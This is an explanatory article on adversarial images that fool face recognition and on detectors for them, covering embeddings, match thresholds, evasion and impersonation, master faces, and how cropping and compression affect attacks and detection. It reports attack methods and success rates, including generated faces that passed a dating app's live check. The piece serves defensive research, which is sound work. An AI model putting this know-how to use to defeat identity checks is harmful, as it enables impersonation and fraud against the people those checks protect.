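# Detecting adversarial images in face recognition, and why it is harder than for image classifiers

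## How face matching works and what an adversarial face is

A face recognition system compares photographs of faces to confirm or discover who is in them. Phones use such systems to unlock, banks to approve payments, border gates to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police forces to search collections of mugshots. Since the mid-2010s, most of these systems have used deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training on example images. As with other image-recognition networks, someone can change the network's answer by altering a photograph in the right way, often too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial face is a face image that someone has altered or generated to change the answer.

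One defence is a detector, a separate component that flags incoming images it scores as adversarial. Much of the research on detectors began with classifiers, networks that sort images into a fixed list of categories. A face matcher works differently, which affects how well a detector performs.

### From photograph to decision

Face recognition covers two tasks. In verification, used at a passport gate, the system compares a new image, called the probe, with one enrolled image (the photograph on file, or the numbers computed from it) and decides whether they show the same person. In identification, used in a mugshot search, the system compares the probe with a gallery of enrolled people and returns any matches it finds.

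*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes verification as a fixed series of steps. First, a component called a face detector finds the face and draws a box around it. Despite its name, it does not detect attacks. The software then aligns the face by marking landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the picture until they sit in standard positions. The survey reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recognition network from 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. Cropping and resizing also disturb any changes an attacker has made to the image.

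The recognition network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that images of one person lie close together and images of different people lie far apart. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that later studies of adversarial faces have repeatedly attacked. It takes a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, aligned on five facial points, and produces 512 numbers.

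ArcFace learns to do this by training on a classification task. In one version, the training set held 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, about 68 each, and the network had to pick the right person for every photograph. The network's last layer holds one direction per person, which serves as a centre for that person's photographs. Training pushes each embedding towards the right centre, and ArcFace makes the task harder by lowering the right person's score. If θ is the angle between an embedding and a centre, each wrong person scores 64·cos θ, while the right person scores 64·cos(θ + 0.5). An embedding therefore has to be at least 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, closer to the right centre than to any other before the training counts it as correct. After training, engineers discard the last layer. The remaining network can turn any face into 512 numbers, even if the person was not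 in the training set.

To compare two embeddings, the system treats each as an arrow from the origin and takes the cosine of the angle between them. This is the cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (length of a × length of b)

If each arrow had two numbers instead of 512, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) would each have length 5, and their similarity would be (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. Arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0, and arrows pointing in opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

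In the last step, the system compares this score with the match threshold and declares the two faces to be the same person if the score is higher. The usual way to choose the threshold is to fix a false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. Deb, Liu and Jain (2020), in *FaceGuard*, did this for ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. They scored every possible pair of photographs and set the false match rate at 0.1%, which put the threshold at 0.36. LFW contains about 87 million pairs of different people, so at this rate the system still wrongly accepts about 87,000 of them.

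Suppose a traveller's probe scores 0.62 against the enrolled image. That is above 0.36, and the gate opens. Now an attacker alters the probe, the score drops to 0.30, and the gate stays shut, although the traveller and the enrolled image are the same as before. In terms of angles, the two embeddings stood about 52 degrees apart, the threshold lies at 69 degrees, and the attack moved them to 73. (Both scores come from an example in FaceGuard, though the 0.62 there belongs to an attacked probe after a program had cleaned it, so it probably understates what an untouched photograph would score.)

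A false match rate of 0.1% is high by the standards of real deployments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites tests of commercial systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. As of 30 March 2026, with the threshold set for one false match in a million, the best system at comparing mugshots missed about one genuine pair in 500. When the probes came from a kiosk camera and the gallery held visa photographs, the misses rose to about one in 30. So even without an attacker, some genuine pairs score below the threshold, and more do when the images are poor.

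The stricter settings matter most for identification, because it compares a face with every person in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, a search through 1,000 strangers at a false match rate of 0.1% would return at least one false match 63% of the time. Some galleries are much larger, such as the mugshot gallery in one of the US tests, which held 1.6 million images.

### Why a face matcher is not a classifier

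A closed-set classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes. One trained on cats, dogs and horses gives any picture three scores and outputs the class with the highest score, even if the picture shows a goat. Each class normally has many training images, and the boundaries between classes don't change after training.

Engineers can set up face recognition this way too, provided the training data includes everyone the system will have to recognize. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, call this the closed-set protocol. In the open-set protocol, the people the system encounters in use are usually absent from the training data. Open-set recognition is harder and closer to practice, because a border agency can't retrain its network every time somebody gets a passport. To test it fairly, researchers have to use different people for training and testing. Deng and colleagues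 removed from their evaluation anyone who appeared in both sets.

Face matching has no list of classes to choose from, so it depends on the distances between embeddings. Liu and colleagues say that, ideally, the largest distance between two images of the same person should be smaller than the smallest distance between images of two different people. This is difficult to achieve because one person looks different with age, lighting and head angle, and some strangers look alike. Ordinary classifier training only needs to put the people in the training set on the right sides of some boundaries, which can leave one person's embeddings widely spread. ArcFace uses its 29-degree handicap for this reason, and SphereFace uses a similar one.

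Face matchers and image classifiers also differ in how many images they have of each person or class. Of the 5,749 people in LFW, only 1,680 have two or more photographs, and the other 4,069 have one. A passport gate also has only one enrolled image of most travellers. The network may have trained on dozens of pictures of each person in its training set, but for the person at the camera it has one enrolled image and one probe.

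### What makes an image adversarial

The standard definition starts from a clean image x and adds a change d:

x′ = x + d, with every entry of d between −ε and +ε

The Greek letter epsilon stands for the limit on how far any single pixel value may move. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, set it to 5/255. An ordinary image file records the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each number change by at most 5, about 2% of the range. For example, a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 195 to 205.

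A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 numbers, and each has a little influence on the final similarity score. When a camera adds random noise, some of the changes push the score up and others push it down, so most of the effect cancels. An attacker chooses the direction of every change so that they all push the score the same way. If every number had equal influence and the score responded linearly, the chosen pattern would shift the score by nearly 200 times (the square root of 37,632) the typical effect of random noise of the same size. Real networks are not that simple, but the calculation shows how a picture that looks untouched can get a very different score.

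Without the limit ε, the formula would exclude nothing, because any two pictures of the same size differ by some d. Many attacks on faces change pixels by more than a small limit, for example by repainting the lips or warping the face, but are designed to look natural. Researchers then need another measure of closeness, such as structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. In tests by Deb and colleagues, an attack that adds faint noise to the whole image averaged 0.89 on this measure, and one that warps the face averaged 0.55. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, emphasize that an adversarial image is one somebody altered on purpose to fool a model. A photograph blurred by accident may also fail to match, but it is not adversarial by this definition.

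### The families of attack

Gradient-based attacks calculate how fast the model's output would change with each pixel value, then use this gradient to make small changes across the whole picture. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 does this in one step, while projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps and is usually more effective. In Deb and colleagues' tests, ArcFace accepted 99.82% of genuine pairs without an attack, 26% after the one-step attack and 5% after the repeated one.

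In a generative attack, a second network generates the change, often a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make convincing pictures by competing with a network trained to detect fakes. Adv-Makeup (2021) and AMT-GAN (2022) produce changes that resemble cosmetics. AdvFaces alters mainly the eyes, nose and mouth, and it reduced the share of genuine pairs that ArcFace accepted to 0.17%. These attacks leave traces quite unlike faint noise, and Wang and colleagues look for patches of odd colour around the facial features.

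A deep-feature attack moves a face image's embedding away from that of the person's own enrolled image (evasion) or towards that of somebody else's (impersonation). Attacks on classifiers try to change a label, which an open-set face matcher doesn't have. The term refers mainly to the attacker's target rather than the technique, so it covers both gradient-based and generative methods. Several of the standard attacks were developed for object classifiers, and Deb and colleagues had to rewrite the attacks' objectives before using them against a face matcher.

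Physical attacks change the face before the camera records it, using printed glasses frames, stickers or masks. No pixel limit applies, but the attack must still work when the angle, lighting and camera change. Researchers disagree on where to draw the line between these attacks and spoofing, such as holding up a video of someone else. Vakhshiteh and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as mainly digital but include some physical ones, while Kilany and Mahfouz classify glasses and masks as spoofing and reserve "adversarial" for faint noise added to the probe.

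### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attacker needs to know a model's structure and trained weights to compute its gradient. Researchers call an attack that uses this knowledge a white-box attack. Operators of face recognition systems seldom publish these details, so most attackers are limited to black-box attacks, which work without them.

Keeping a model secret gives limited protection because adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image made against one model also changes the decisions of another. An attacker can therefore make the image using a substitute model and then present it to the real system. A plausible explanation for transfer is that networks trained for the same job on similar photographs come to depend on similar features, so a change that lowers the similarity score in one tends to lower it in another. Consistent with this, Vakhshiteh and colleagues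 report that transfer is easier between networks with the same architecture and different training data than between networks with different architectures.

For a public competition in 2025, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues made attack images with a public ArcFace model that was not among the systems under test (*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*). The best recognition system had an error rate of about 4% on clean pairs, and it blurred each image beforehand to weaken any attack. One gradient-based method, which places its noise in small patches, still evaded this system in 41% of attempts, and another gradient-based method did so in 14%. Attacks therefore transfer unevenly, but an attacker who can try several methods does not need all of them to work.

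### What a detector does and how to score it

A detector takes an image and returns a score. In FaceGuard, the score runs from 0 for clean to 1 for adversarial, and the system treats an image as an attack when its score passes an alarm threshold. This threshold is separate from the match threshold, which applies to a pair of faces. A detector of this kind can flag a photograph without identifying the person in it.

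Detection leaves the recognition network unchanged. The main alternative, hardening, changes the network itself, most often through adversarial training, in which engineers mix attacked images into the training data. This can reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. When Deb and colleagues trained FaceNet this way, its accuracy on LFW fell from 99.13% to 98.27%. In their comparison of defences for ArcFace, one well-known form of adversarial training also made the system perform worse under attack, accepting 11% of attacked genuine pairs, compared with 34% with no defence. Deb and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their figures don't settle how well hardening works.

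Cleaning, also called purification, tries to remove the attacker's change and recover the original face. FaceGuard's cleaner raised the acceptance of attacked genuine pairs from 34% to 77%. But a cleaner that processes every image also alters unattacked ones, and the five earlier cleaners in the comparison lost 2 to 6 percentage points on clean pairs. FaceGuard lost 0.01 points because it cleans only the images its detector flags. A good detector can therefore help even an operator who would rather repair images than reject them.

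A detector's missed-attack rate is the share of attacks it passes as clean, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Biometric standards use the abbreviation APCER for the missed-attack rate and BPCER for the false-alarm rate. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more images of honest users.

Many papers report accuracy, the share of all images that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on what proportion of the images are adversarial. If 99 of every 100 images are clean, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

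The other common figure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots caught attacks against false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random clean image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a detector gives three attacks the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean images 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a clean image, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With the alarm threshold at 0.6, this detector misses one attack in three and raises no false alarms. At 0.3, it catches every attack and flags one clean image in three. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, so an operator who knows only the AUC can't tell how many attacks will get through at the threshold they have to set before the attacks arrive.

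## Deciding what the detector must catch: evasion and impersonation

A missed-attack rate means little without a definition of what counts as an attack. A person attacking a face matcher usually wants either to avoid matching their own enrolled image (evasion) or to match somebody else's (impersonation).

Whether an operator should worry more about evasion or impersonation depends on what the system is for. As Massoli, Carrara and colleagues point out in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), impersonation is the main danger at the door to a restricted area, because admitting a stranger does more harm than refusing an employee. In a search for wanted people, the main danger is evasion, because a suspect who fails to match walks past undetected. Some attackers need both, such as the wanted criminal described by Nazari, Branco and Jourdan in *Generalized Attacks on Face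 Verification Systems* (2023), who applies for a licence online with a photograph that must match another person's record but not the criminal's own. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) also describes an attacker who makes several surveillance systems far apart report the same person at once, which would confuse a police investigation.

### Both attacks as conditions on the score

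Call the untouched probe x, the altered probe x′, the enrolled image e and the match threshold t. Then:

- Evasion: x and e show the same person. similarity(x, e) is above t, and similarity(x′, e) is not.
- Impersonation: x and e show different people. similarity(x, e) is not above t, and similarity(x′, e) is.

The attack at the passport gate was an evasion because it lowered a genuine pair's score from 0.62 to 0.30, below the ArcFace threshold of 0.36. An attack that raises the score of two strangers from 0.02 to 0.40, above the same threshold, is an impersonation. Some researchers use distance instead of similarity. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × similarity, so the distance threshold of 1.055 that Nazari and colleagues use for FaceNet corresponds to a similarity of about 0.44.

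### Leaving a region and entering one

The embeddings that match an enrolled face at a cosine-similarity threshold of 0.36 form a cap on a sphere, extending 69 degrees in every direction from the enrolled embedding. In 512 dimensions, this cap covers almost none of the sphere, because nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. A cap with the same angle would cover about a third of an ordinary globe.

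The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. This is the simplest case of a more general result in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025). A threshold of 0.36 is about eight standard deviations above the average. If face embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, a stranger's cosine with the target would exceed the threshold about twice in 100 quadrillion attempts.

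The evader's probe starts 52 degrees from the enrolled image, so the shortest way out of the cap is 17 degrees. The impersonator's probe starts about 90 degrees from the victim, so the shortest way in is 21 degrees. These distances are similar, but many more directions work for the evader. Pushing the evader's embedding in a random direction lowers the score to roughly 0.62 times the cosine of the push angle, which is below 0.36 once the push exceeds about 54 degrees. A large enough random push can therefore cause evasion. But a random push of any size leaves the impersonator's score near 0, because hardly any directions lead towards the victim.

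*AdvFaces* (2019) reports attack success rates of up to 97.22% for evasion and 24.30% for impersonation with the same generative method.

Real embeddings, though, crowd together in some parts of the sphere and leave others empty. In Deb and colleagues' test, one pair of strangers in 1,000 scored above 0.36, about 50 trillion times the rate that an even spread would give. With an even spread, a threshold of about 0.14 would have held false matches to one in 1,000. Kim and colleagues found that embeddings of people of the same gender or race tend to lie close together. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) tried to alter photographs of a dozen actors to match every person in a large dataset, and the results varied a good deal between actors. They suggest that a face near the average is already close to many others, while a distinctive face, such as Hugh Laurie's,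 needs more visible changes. An average success rate for impersonation therefore hides the difference between easy and hard pairs, and an attacker who can choose the victim will presumably choose an easy one.

### Where the altered embedding ends up

An obvious way to build a detector would be to look for embeddings in odd places. The geometry makes this unpromising for both attacks.

After a successful evasion, the embedding lies outside the cap around the attacker's enrolled image, as do the embeddings of nearly everyone else. A closed-set classifier can treat an input that resembles none of its classes as suspicious, but an open-set face matcher routinely processes faces that aren't enrolled, so an unfamiliar embedding is normal. A refusal is also weak evidence of an attack. At the miss rate of one in 30 from the US kiosk tests, 10,000 honest travellers produce about 333 refusals, and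 a handful of evaders among them would look much like people who had blinked or stood in bad light.

After a successful impersonation, the embedding lies inside the victim's cap, as the embedding of a genuine new photograph of the victim would. A high score is normal for the victim, and the 512 numbers in the final embedding need not be unusual either.

A detector needs information that is not in the final score. It can examine the pixels, or the intermediate results that the network computes on the way to the embedding, as Massoli and colleagues' detector does. For impersonation, it could also check whether the photograph and the embedding agree, since the photograph still looks like the attacker while the embedding is close to the victim's. This check is harder to set up for evasion, because almost any face could belong to someone who is not enrolled.

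### Testing both attacks on one system

Massoli and colleagues tested both attacks on the same verification system, using photographs of 500 people from the VGGFace2 dataset and a network that produces embeddings. They set the match threshold at 0.448, where the system accepts pairs of different people at the same rate as it rejects pairs of the same person. This equal error rate was about 4%.

The deep-feature attack changes a photograph until its embedding is closest to the wrong person's average embedding. In its mildest version, it changes no pixel value by more than 5 out of 255. It was compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based method that is among the strongest against classifiers. Both attacks were tested in targeted form, which aims at a chosen person, and untargeted form, which accepts any wrong person.

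| Attack | Pairs of different people accepted, before → after | Genuine pairs refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-feature, targeted | 4.0% → 92.8% | 5.4% → 18.9% |
| Deep-feature, untargeted | 19.9% → 81.5% | 4.1% → 9.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 50.5% → 34.9% | 4.0% → 17.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 8.0% → 9.3% | 4.0% → 6.2% |

Impersonation rarely happened by accident, but with the deep-feature attack it worked more than nine times in ten. The Carlini–Wagner attack did poorly, and its targeted version lowered the share of accepted pairs. An attack on a classifier only has to push the image across a boundary between labels, which it can do without bringing the embedding near any real photograph of the new person. Consistent with this, Massoli and colleagues found that the classifier attacks ended up further from the wrong person's average embedding than the deep-feature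 attack did.

In the table, half of the pairs for the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack were accepted before the attack, although about 4% of strangers should be at this threshold. Those pairs can't have been a fair sample of strangers, so the fall to 34.9% is hard to interpret. The untargeted row supports this conclusion, since it starts from a more believable 8.0% and shows almost no effect. The 19.9% in the second row is easier to explain, because an untargeted attack tends to end at whoever was already nearest, so many of these pairs were probably lookalikes.

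The evasion column seems to contradict the geometry, since evasion was much less successful than impersonation. Neither version of the attack was designed to push the similarity below the verification threshold, and the untargeted version stopped as soon as the nearest average embedding belonged to someone else. Suppose an altered photograph has a similarity of 0.70 with its owner's average and 0.71 with another person's. An identification search now returns the wrong person, so the attack stops. In verification, the same photograph still scores around 0.70 against its owner, far above the threshold of 0.448, and passes. Massoli and colleagues give this early stop as the reason the untargeted version evaded less often than the targeted one, which had to move the embedding further.

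The threshold also made impersonation easier and evasion harder, because a system that accepts 4% of strangers counts a wide region around each enrolled face as a match. Real deployments use much stricter thresholds, which shrink that region and so help the evader and hinder the impersonator. The experiment is therefore consistent with *AdvFaces* and with the 2025 competition, in which evasion did more damage than impersonation. It measures how well an attack designed for one task carries over to another, and is weak evidence of how hard evasion is for an attacker who aims for it.

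### Matchers and classifiers under the same attacks

Matchers and classifiers may also differ in how easy they are to fool. In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues attacked five face recognition networks, each in a closed-set and an open-set form. The closed-set systems had to identify which of 100 people from the training data was in a photograph. The open-set systems had to decide whether two photographs from LFW showed the same person, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The table gives the evasion success rates for attackers who knew neither the network's structure nor its training data.

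| System | Faint noise (projected gradient descent) | Stickers | Glasses frames | Face masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, closed-set | 40% | 5% | 23% | 26% |
| VGGFace, open-set | 26% | 56% | 79% | 67% |
| FaceNet, closed-set | 83% | 1% | 13% | 30% |
| FaceNet, open-set | 55% | 13% | 54% | 62% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. That was true for the three attacks that cover part of the face, sometimes by a wide margin, but faint noise worked better against the closed-set version of both networks. This exception matters because most adversarial-image detectors look for faint noise.

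The comparison in the table also has limits. Each figure rests on only 100 test photographs, so a difference of a few points could be chance, and the two forms of system were tested on different people and different tasks. Tong and colleagues also count every error as an attack success, including genuine pairs that the matcher would have refused anyway. Those refusals can't explain the whole gap. Stickers succeeded against open-set FaceNet only 13% of the time, so the ordinary refusal rate was probably no higher than 13%, while glasses frames succeeded 54% of the time. A plausible reason for the gap is that a classifier errs only if one of the other 99 people scores higher than the right one, whereas a matcher errs as soon as the similarity falls far enough. Covering a fifth of someone's face with stickers readily lowers that similarity.

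Rozsa and colleagues offer a fairer comparison for impersonation because they kept the network and the people the same. With full access to the network, they attacked VGGFace once as a classifier of 2,622 people and once as a matcher that compared embeddings with each person's average, at a false match rate of 0.1%. About 98% of attempts succeeded against the classifier, where the attackers could not impersonate 41 to 45 of the people, while all attempts succeeded against the matcher, with changes that were slightly harder to see. The difference is small but agrees with most of the FACESEC results. Both studies measure how easily an attack fools the system, and an attack that does so easily may still be easy to detect. However, the less visible changes in the matcher attacks leave less for a pixel-based detector to find.

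### One image, several comparisons

A classifier gives each image one label. An attacker who gets it to output "dog" for a picture of a cat has also stopped it from outputting "cat", so a successful targeted attack is also an untargeted one. A face matcher instead decides whether each pair of images shows the same person, so one probe can match two different people.

If two strangers' embeddings are at right angles, a point midway between them is 45 degrees from each and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both, about twice the threshold of 0.36. An attacker who shifts their embedding towards the victim's will therefore match the victim well before they stop matching themselves.

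In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how often impersonation images no longer match the attacker. They made the images from LFW photographs with seven existing methods. On the model used to make them, between 52% and nearly 100% of the images no longer matched the attacker, depending on the method, compared with between 0% and 18% on other models. With one method, about a quarter of the images impersonated the victim on other models, but only 2% of them no longer matched the attacker on one of those models and 18% on another.

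This can help an operator. If the attacker is also enrolled, a search with the altered photograph may return both the attacker and the target, so a probe that strongly matches two unrelated records is worth checking. This check may become less reliable, since Zhou and colleagues then showed that an attacker can raise the evasion rate without losing impersonation, in the best case from 13% to 37.5% on a model the attacker had not used.

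Enrolling more images of a person makes evasion harder and impersonation easier. If the gallery holds five photographs of a suspect, an evading probe has to score below the threshold against all five, while an impersonating probe has to score above it against only one of the victim's photographs. The same altered image can succeed against a passport photograph and fail against a newer one from a visa application.

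This makes "adversarial" an awkward label. Nazari and colleagues define both attacks only by the distance between two images. Image A impersonates image B if the distance is within the threshold, and dodges B if it isn't. Taken literally, this means that every ordinary photograph dodges every photograph of a stranger, and that two genuine photographs of one person impersonate each other. An attacker can use the definition as a target, but a detector can't use it alone to decide which images are suspect. That also requires knowing whether the image was altered and who is really in it. A detector that sees only the probe can at best determine whether it was altered, not whether the alteration will fool the comparison that follows.

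Detector benchmarks mostly label an image as adversarial if somebody ran an attack program on it, whether or not the attack worked. Nearly all the images with that label can therefore be failed attacks. Wang and colleagues report a success rate below 1% when each pixel could change by at most 5 out of 255. Their appendix lists seven gradient-based methods, tried on 7,484 faces against ArcFace, with success rates from 0.01% (about one image) to 1.72% (about 129 images). Only one method exceeded 1%, and only at the stricter of two match thresholds. The appendix used coarser steps than the main experiments, and Wang and colleagues say that finer steps may raise success slightly. The low rates come largely from the small pixel limit, since the strongest method succeeded 87% of the time at a limit of 10 out of 255.

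More than 98% of the images that these seven methods produced at the smaller limit therefore did not fool the system, yet flagging them counts as a success for the detector. Detecting failed attempts is useful, since a bank would want to know that someone had tried. But if 17 of 1,000 altered images fool the matcher, a detector could miss all 17, catch the other 983 and have a missed-attack rate of only 1.7%. Judging whether a detector protects the matcher requires a separate missed-attack rate for the images that succeeded.

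### Faces with nothing added

The formula x′ = x + d applies only when the attacker has added something to a clean original, and some images that fool face matchers have no original.

One kind is the master face, a generated face meant to match many people at once, so that an attacker can try it without knowing who is enrolled. In theory, such a face should match few people if the matcher separates people well. If the enrolled people's embeddings were all at right angles to one another, a single embedding could score above 0.36 with at most seven of them. But if every pair of people in a group has a similarity of just 0.13, the point at the centre of the group matches everyone in it, however large the group is.

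Earlier researchers had reported master faces that matched 17% to 22% of the people in a test set. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the published images on six newer networks, including ArcFace, with three datasets. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the images matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, about as many as an ordinary stranger's photograph would match. The earlier researchers had tuned their images to particular older networks and, it seems, to the crowded regions of those networks' embedding spaces.

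Terhörst and colleagues also calculated how many people an ideal master face could match if a network separated people perfectly. As the number of dimensions grows, the number of people the network can tell apart rises exponentially, while the number one face can match rises only as roughly the cube of the number of dimensions. They solved the problem exactly for up to ten dimensions and extrapolated from there, so the trend is more reliable than any particular figure for 512 dimensions.

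Their experiments don't cover an attacker with full access to the deployed network. Nazari and colleagues tested that case on FaceNet and made nine images that together matched 57% to 58.5% of the people in LFW. Nine ordinary photographs would match about 0.9% at the same false match rate. The nine adversarial images are slightly altered copies of one photograph and look the same to a casual viewer. Unlike generated master faces, they contain added noise that a detector might find. FaceNet dates from 2015, and a current network may not do as badly, but a low match rate for images made without access to a network doesn't guarantee a low rate for images made with it.

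An attacker can also generate faces that a system accepts as a specific person but that look like somebody else to a human viewer. Kim and colleagues made such faces in 2025, using a method that lets the attacker choose features such as gender. Amazon's commercial face comparison service accepted more than 93% of them as the target person at its default threshold. Up to 13.7% of the pairs scored above 0.99, higher than the level Amazon suggests for law enforcement. Kim and colleagues also put such faces on profiles on a popular dating application. The accounts passed its live face check and received verification badges, although the person taking the check looked visibly different from the profile face, sometimes in gender.

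Kim and colleagues needed only one batch of 100 comparisons, fixed in advance, to get these results. An operator who watches for long series of slightly different queries, a known sign of trial-and-error attacks, would see nothing unusual. The images also lack the faint noise that some detectors are trained to find. Traces of image generation might still reveal such faces, as might a match score that conflicts with how the faces look. A human reviewer with both photographs side by side would probably notice that a man's profile contained a woman's face.

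### When the attacker is protecting their privacy

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* notes that people also use evasion to protect themselves from excessive surveillance, so the person altering the photograph is not always an intruder or a fugitive. Nazari and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who might want an image that the system fails to recognise. A company allegedly used face recognition to keep the lawyer out of its venues because the lawyer's firm was representing clients in a case against the company.

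Two of the ten attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, TIPIM and AMT-GAN, come from research on protecting privacy. The 2021 TIPIM paper describes the method's purpose as "face encryption", and the 2022 AMT-GAN paper has "Protecting Facial Privacy" in its title. Such tools are meant to let people alter their photographs before posting them, so that a system that later collects the pictures can't match them. The benchmark gives these altered photographs the same label as an attempt to break into a bank account.

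The detector cannot determine why someone used AMT-GAN, because the user's reasons do not affect the pixels. A detector that catches more AMT-GAN images therefore also flags more of the people who use the tool to avoid being matched. This is a minor problem for a bank that checks customers who have asked to log in, since an honest customer has little reason to hide from the check. It is a larger problem for an operator who runs the detector over photographs collected from social media. The flagged images would mostly belong to people who never agreed to a comparison, and the flag would mark them as having something to hide.

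## Placing the detector in the verification pipeline

A detector can read a photograph before or after the system crops, aligns, shrinks or compresses it, and each choice gives it different information.

### Before or after the crop

The original file holds the most detail. Suppose a face fills 448 by 448 pixels in an uploaded photograph and the network takes 112 by 112. Shrinking by averaging merges 16 pixels into one, which cuts independent pixel noise to a quarter of its strength. Shrinking also removes many traces of editing, so a detector has more evidence available if it runs on the original file. A detector that runs after the crop gets only the pixels that affect the embedding, but it is easier to train because every face has the same size and position.

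Cropping can also remove the best evidence. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who wear a T-shirt printed with somebody else's face, often while hiding their own. The best earlier method had an error rate of about 12.5% on these attacks. The new method compares the face's vertical position in the full frame with the top of the person's body, which no detector could do from the face crop alone. It separated all 1,608 attack images from 152 genuine ones, but only eight people wore the shirts, in one bright room, and the method would not detect faint adversarial noise.

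The crop affects the attack too. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) ran three evasion attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. They used the same ArcFace model to make the attacks and to match the faces. They varied only how they prepared the images, using seven face finders (programs that draw the box around a face) and four resizing methods. The table gives success rates for LowKey, one of the three attacks.

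| Face finder used to make the attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses RetinaFace | System uses Dlib | System uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 96% | 66% |
| Dlib | 53% | 48% | 100% | 23% |
| MediaPipe | 57% | 54% | 99% | 22% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 53% | 80% | 22% |

The attack nearly always worked when the attacker and the system used the same face detector. When they used different ones, its success rate fell by up to 78 percentage points. The rate barely fell when one used MTCNN and the other used RetinaFace, because these two draw similar boxes around faces.

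The match thresholds explain part of the largest fall in attack success. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each system, at a false match rate of 5%. Attack images made with MTCNN had an average similarity to other photographs of the same person of 0.33 in the Dlib system and 0.18 in the OpenCV system. A lower score means a stronger attack, yet the attack succeeded less often against OpenCV. A false match rate of 5% is also very loose. A stricter threshold would reject more of the weakened images, so attacks would probably lose less of their success in a real deployment.

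The choice of resizing method made little difference, except for nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels and ignores the ones around them. One of the three attacks barely worked when made with this method, even against a system that also used it.

The attack can also shift the box that the face finder draws around a face. When Croft and colleagues reran the face finder, MTCNN, on the altered photographs, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by about 93%. Using the new boxes raised the average similarity between a LowKey image and its clean original from −0.58 to −0.30. The main experiments kept the original boxes, so they slightly overstate how well these attacks work on a complete system.

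These experiments measured attacks on the matcher, so applying them to a detector is an inference. A different crop may stop the attacker's noise from moving the embedding far enough, but the noise remains in the picture, so a detector may still catch the failed attack. But a detector trained only on noise computed directly on 112-pixel crops has seen that noise at one scale and in one position. In use, an attacker may compute the noise on a full-size photograph with a different face finder, and the operator's software then crops and shrinks the image. The detector's training images should go through the same steps, with attacks made using several face finders. Attackers can also prepare for this variation. When Croft and colleagues computed LowKey over several face finders and resizing methods at once, its success against the OpenCV system rose from 66% to 90%.

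Compression is harder to control, because it often happens before the operator receives the file. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, looked for adversarial noise meant to fool deepfake detectors, which judge whether a face is fake. They smoothed each image with a filter and measured how much one deepfake detector's output changed. This separated attacked from clean images with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the source of the attack, but the signal collapsed at a JPEG quality of 70. Operators who compress photographs for storage should run this kind of check before compressing them, and those who receive compressed photographs should test how well the check works on them.

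### Comparing the probe with a trusted photograph

Unlike a classifier, a verification system has two images to compare. If the operator trusts one of them, a detector can check whether the other differs from it in a normal way. Researchers call this differential detection.

In *Differential Anomaly Detection for Facial Images*, Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues (2021) computed an ArcFace embedding for each photograph in a pair and subtracted one from the other. They trained a model on these differences using only genuine pairs, so that it learned how ageing, lighting and head angle normally change the embedding. The model then flagged any pair whose difference was unusual. Training without examples of attacks helps when the next attack is unknown.

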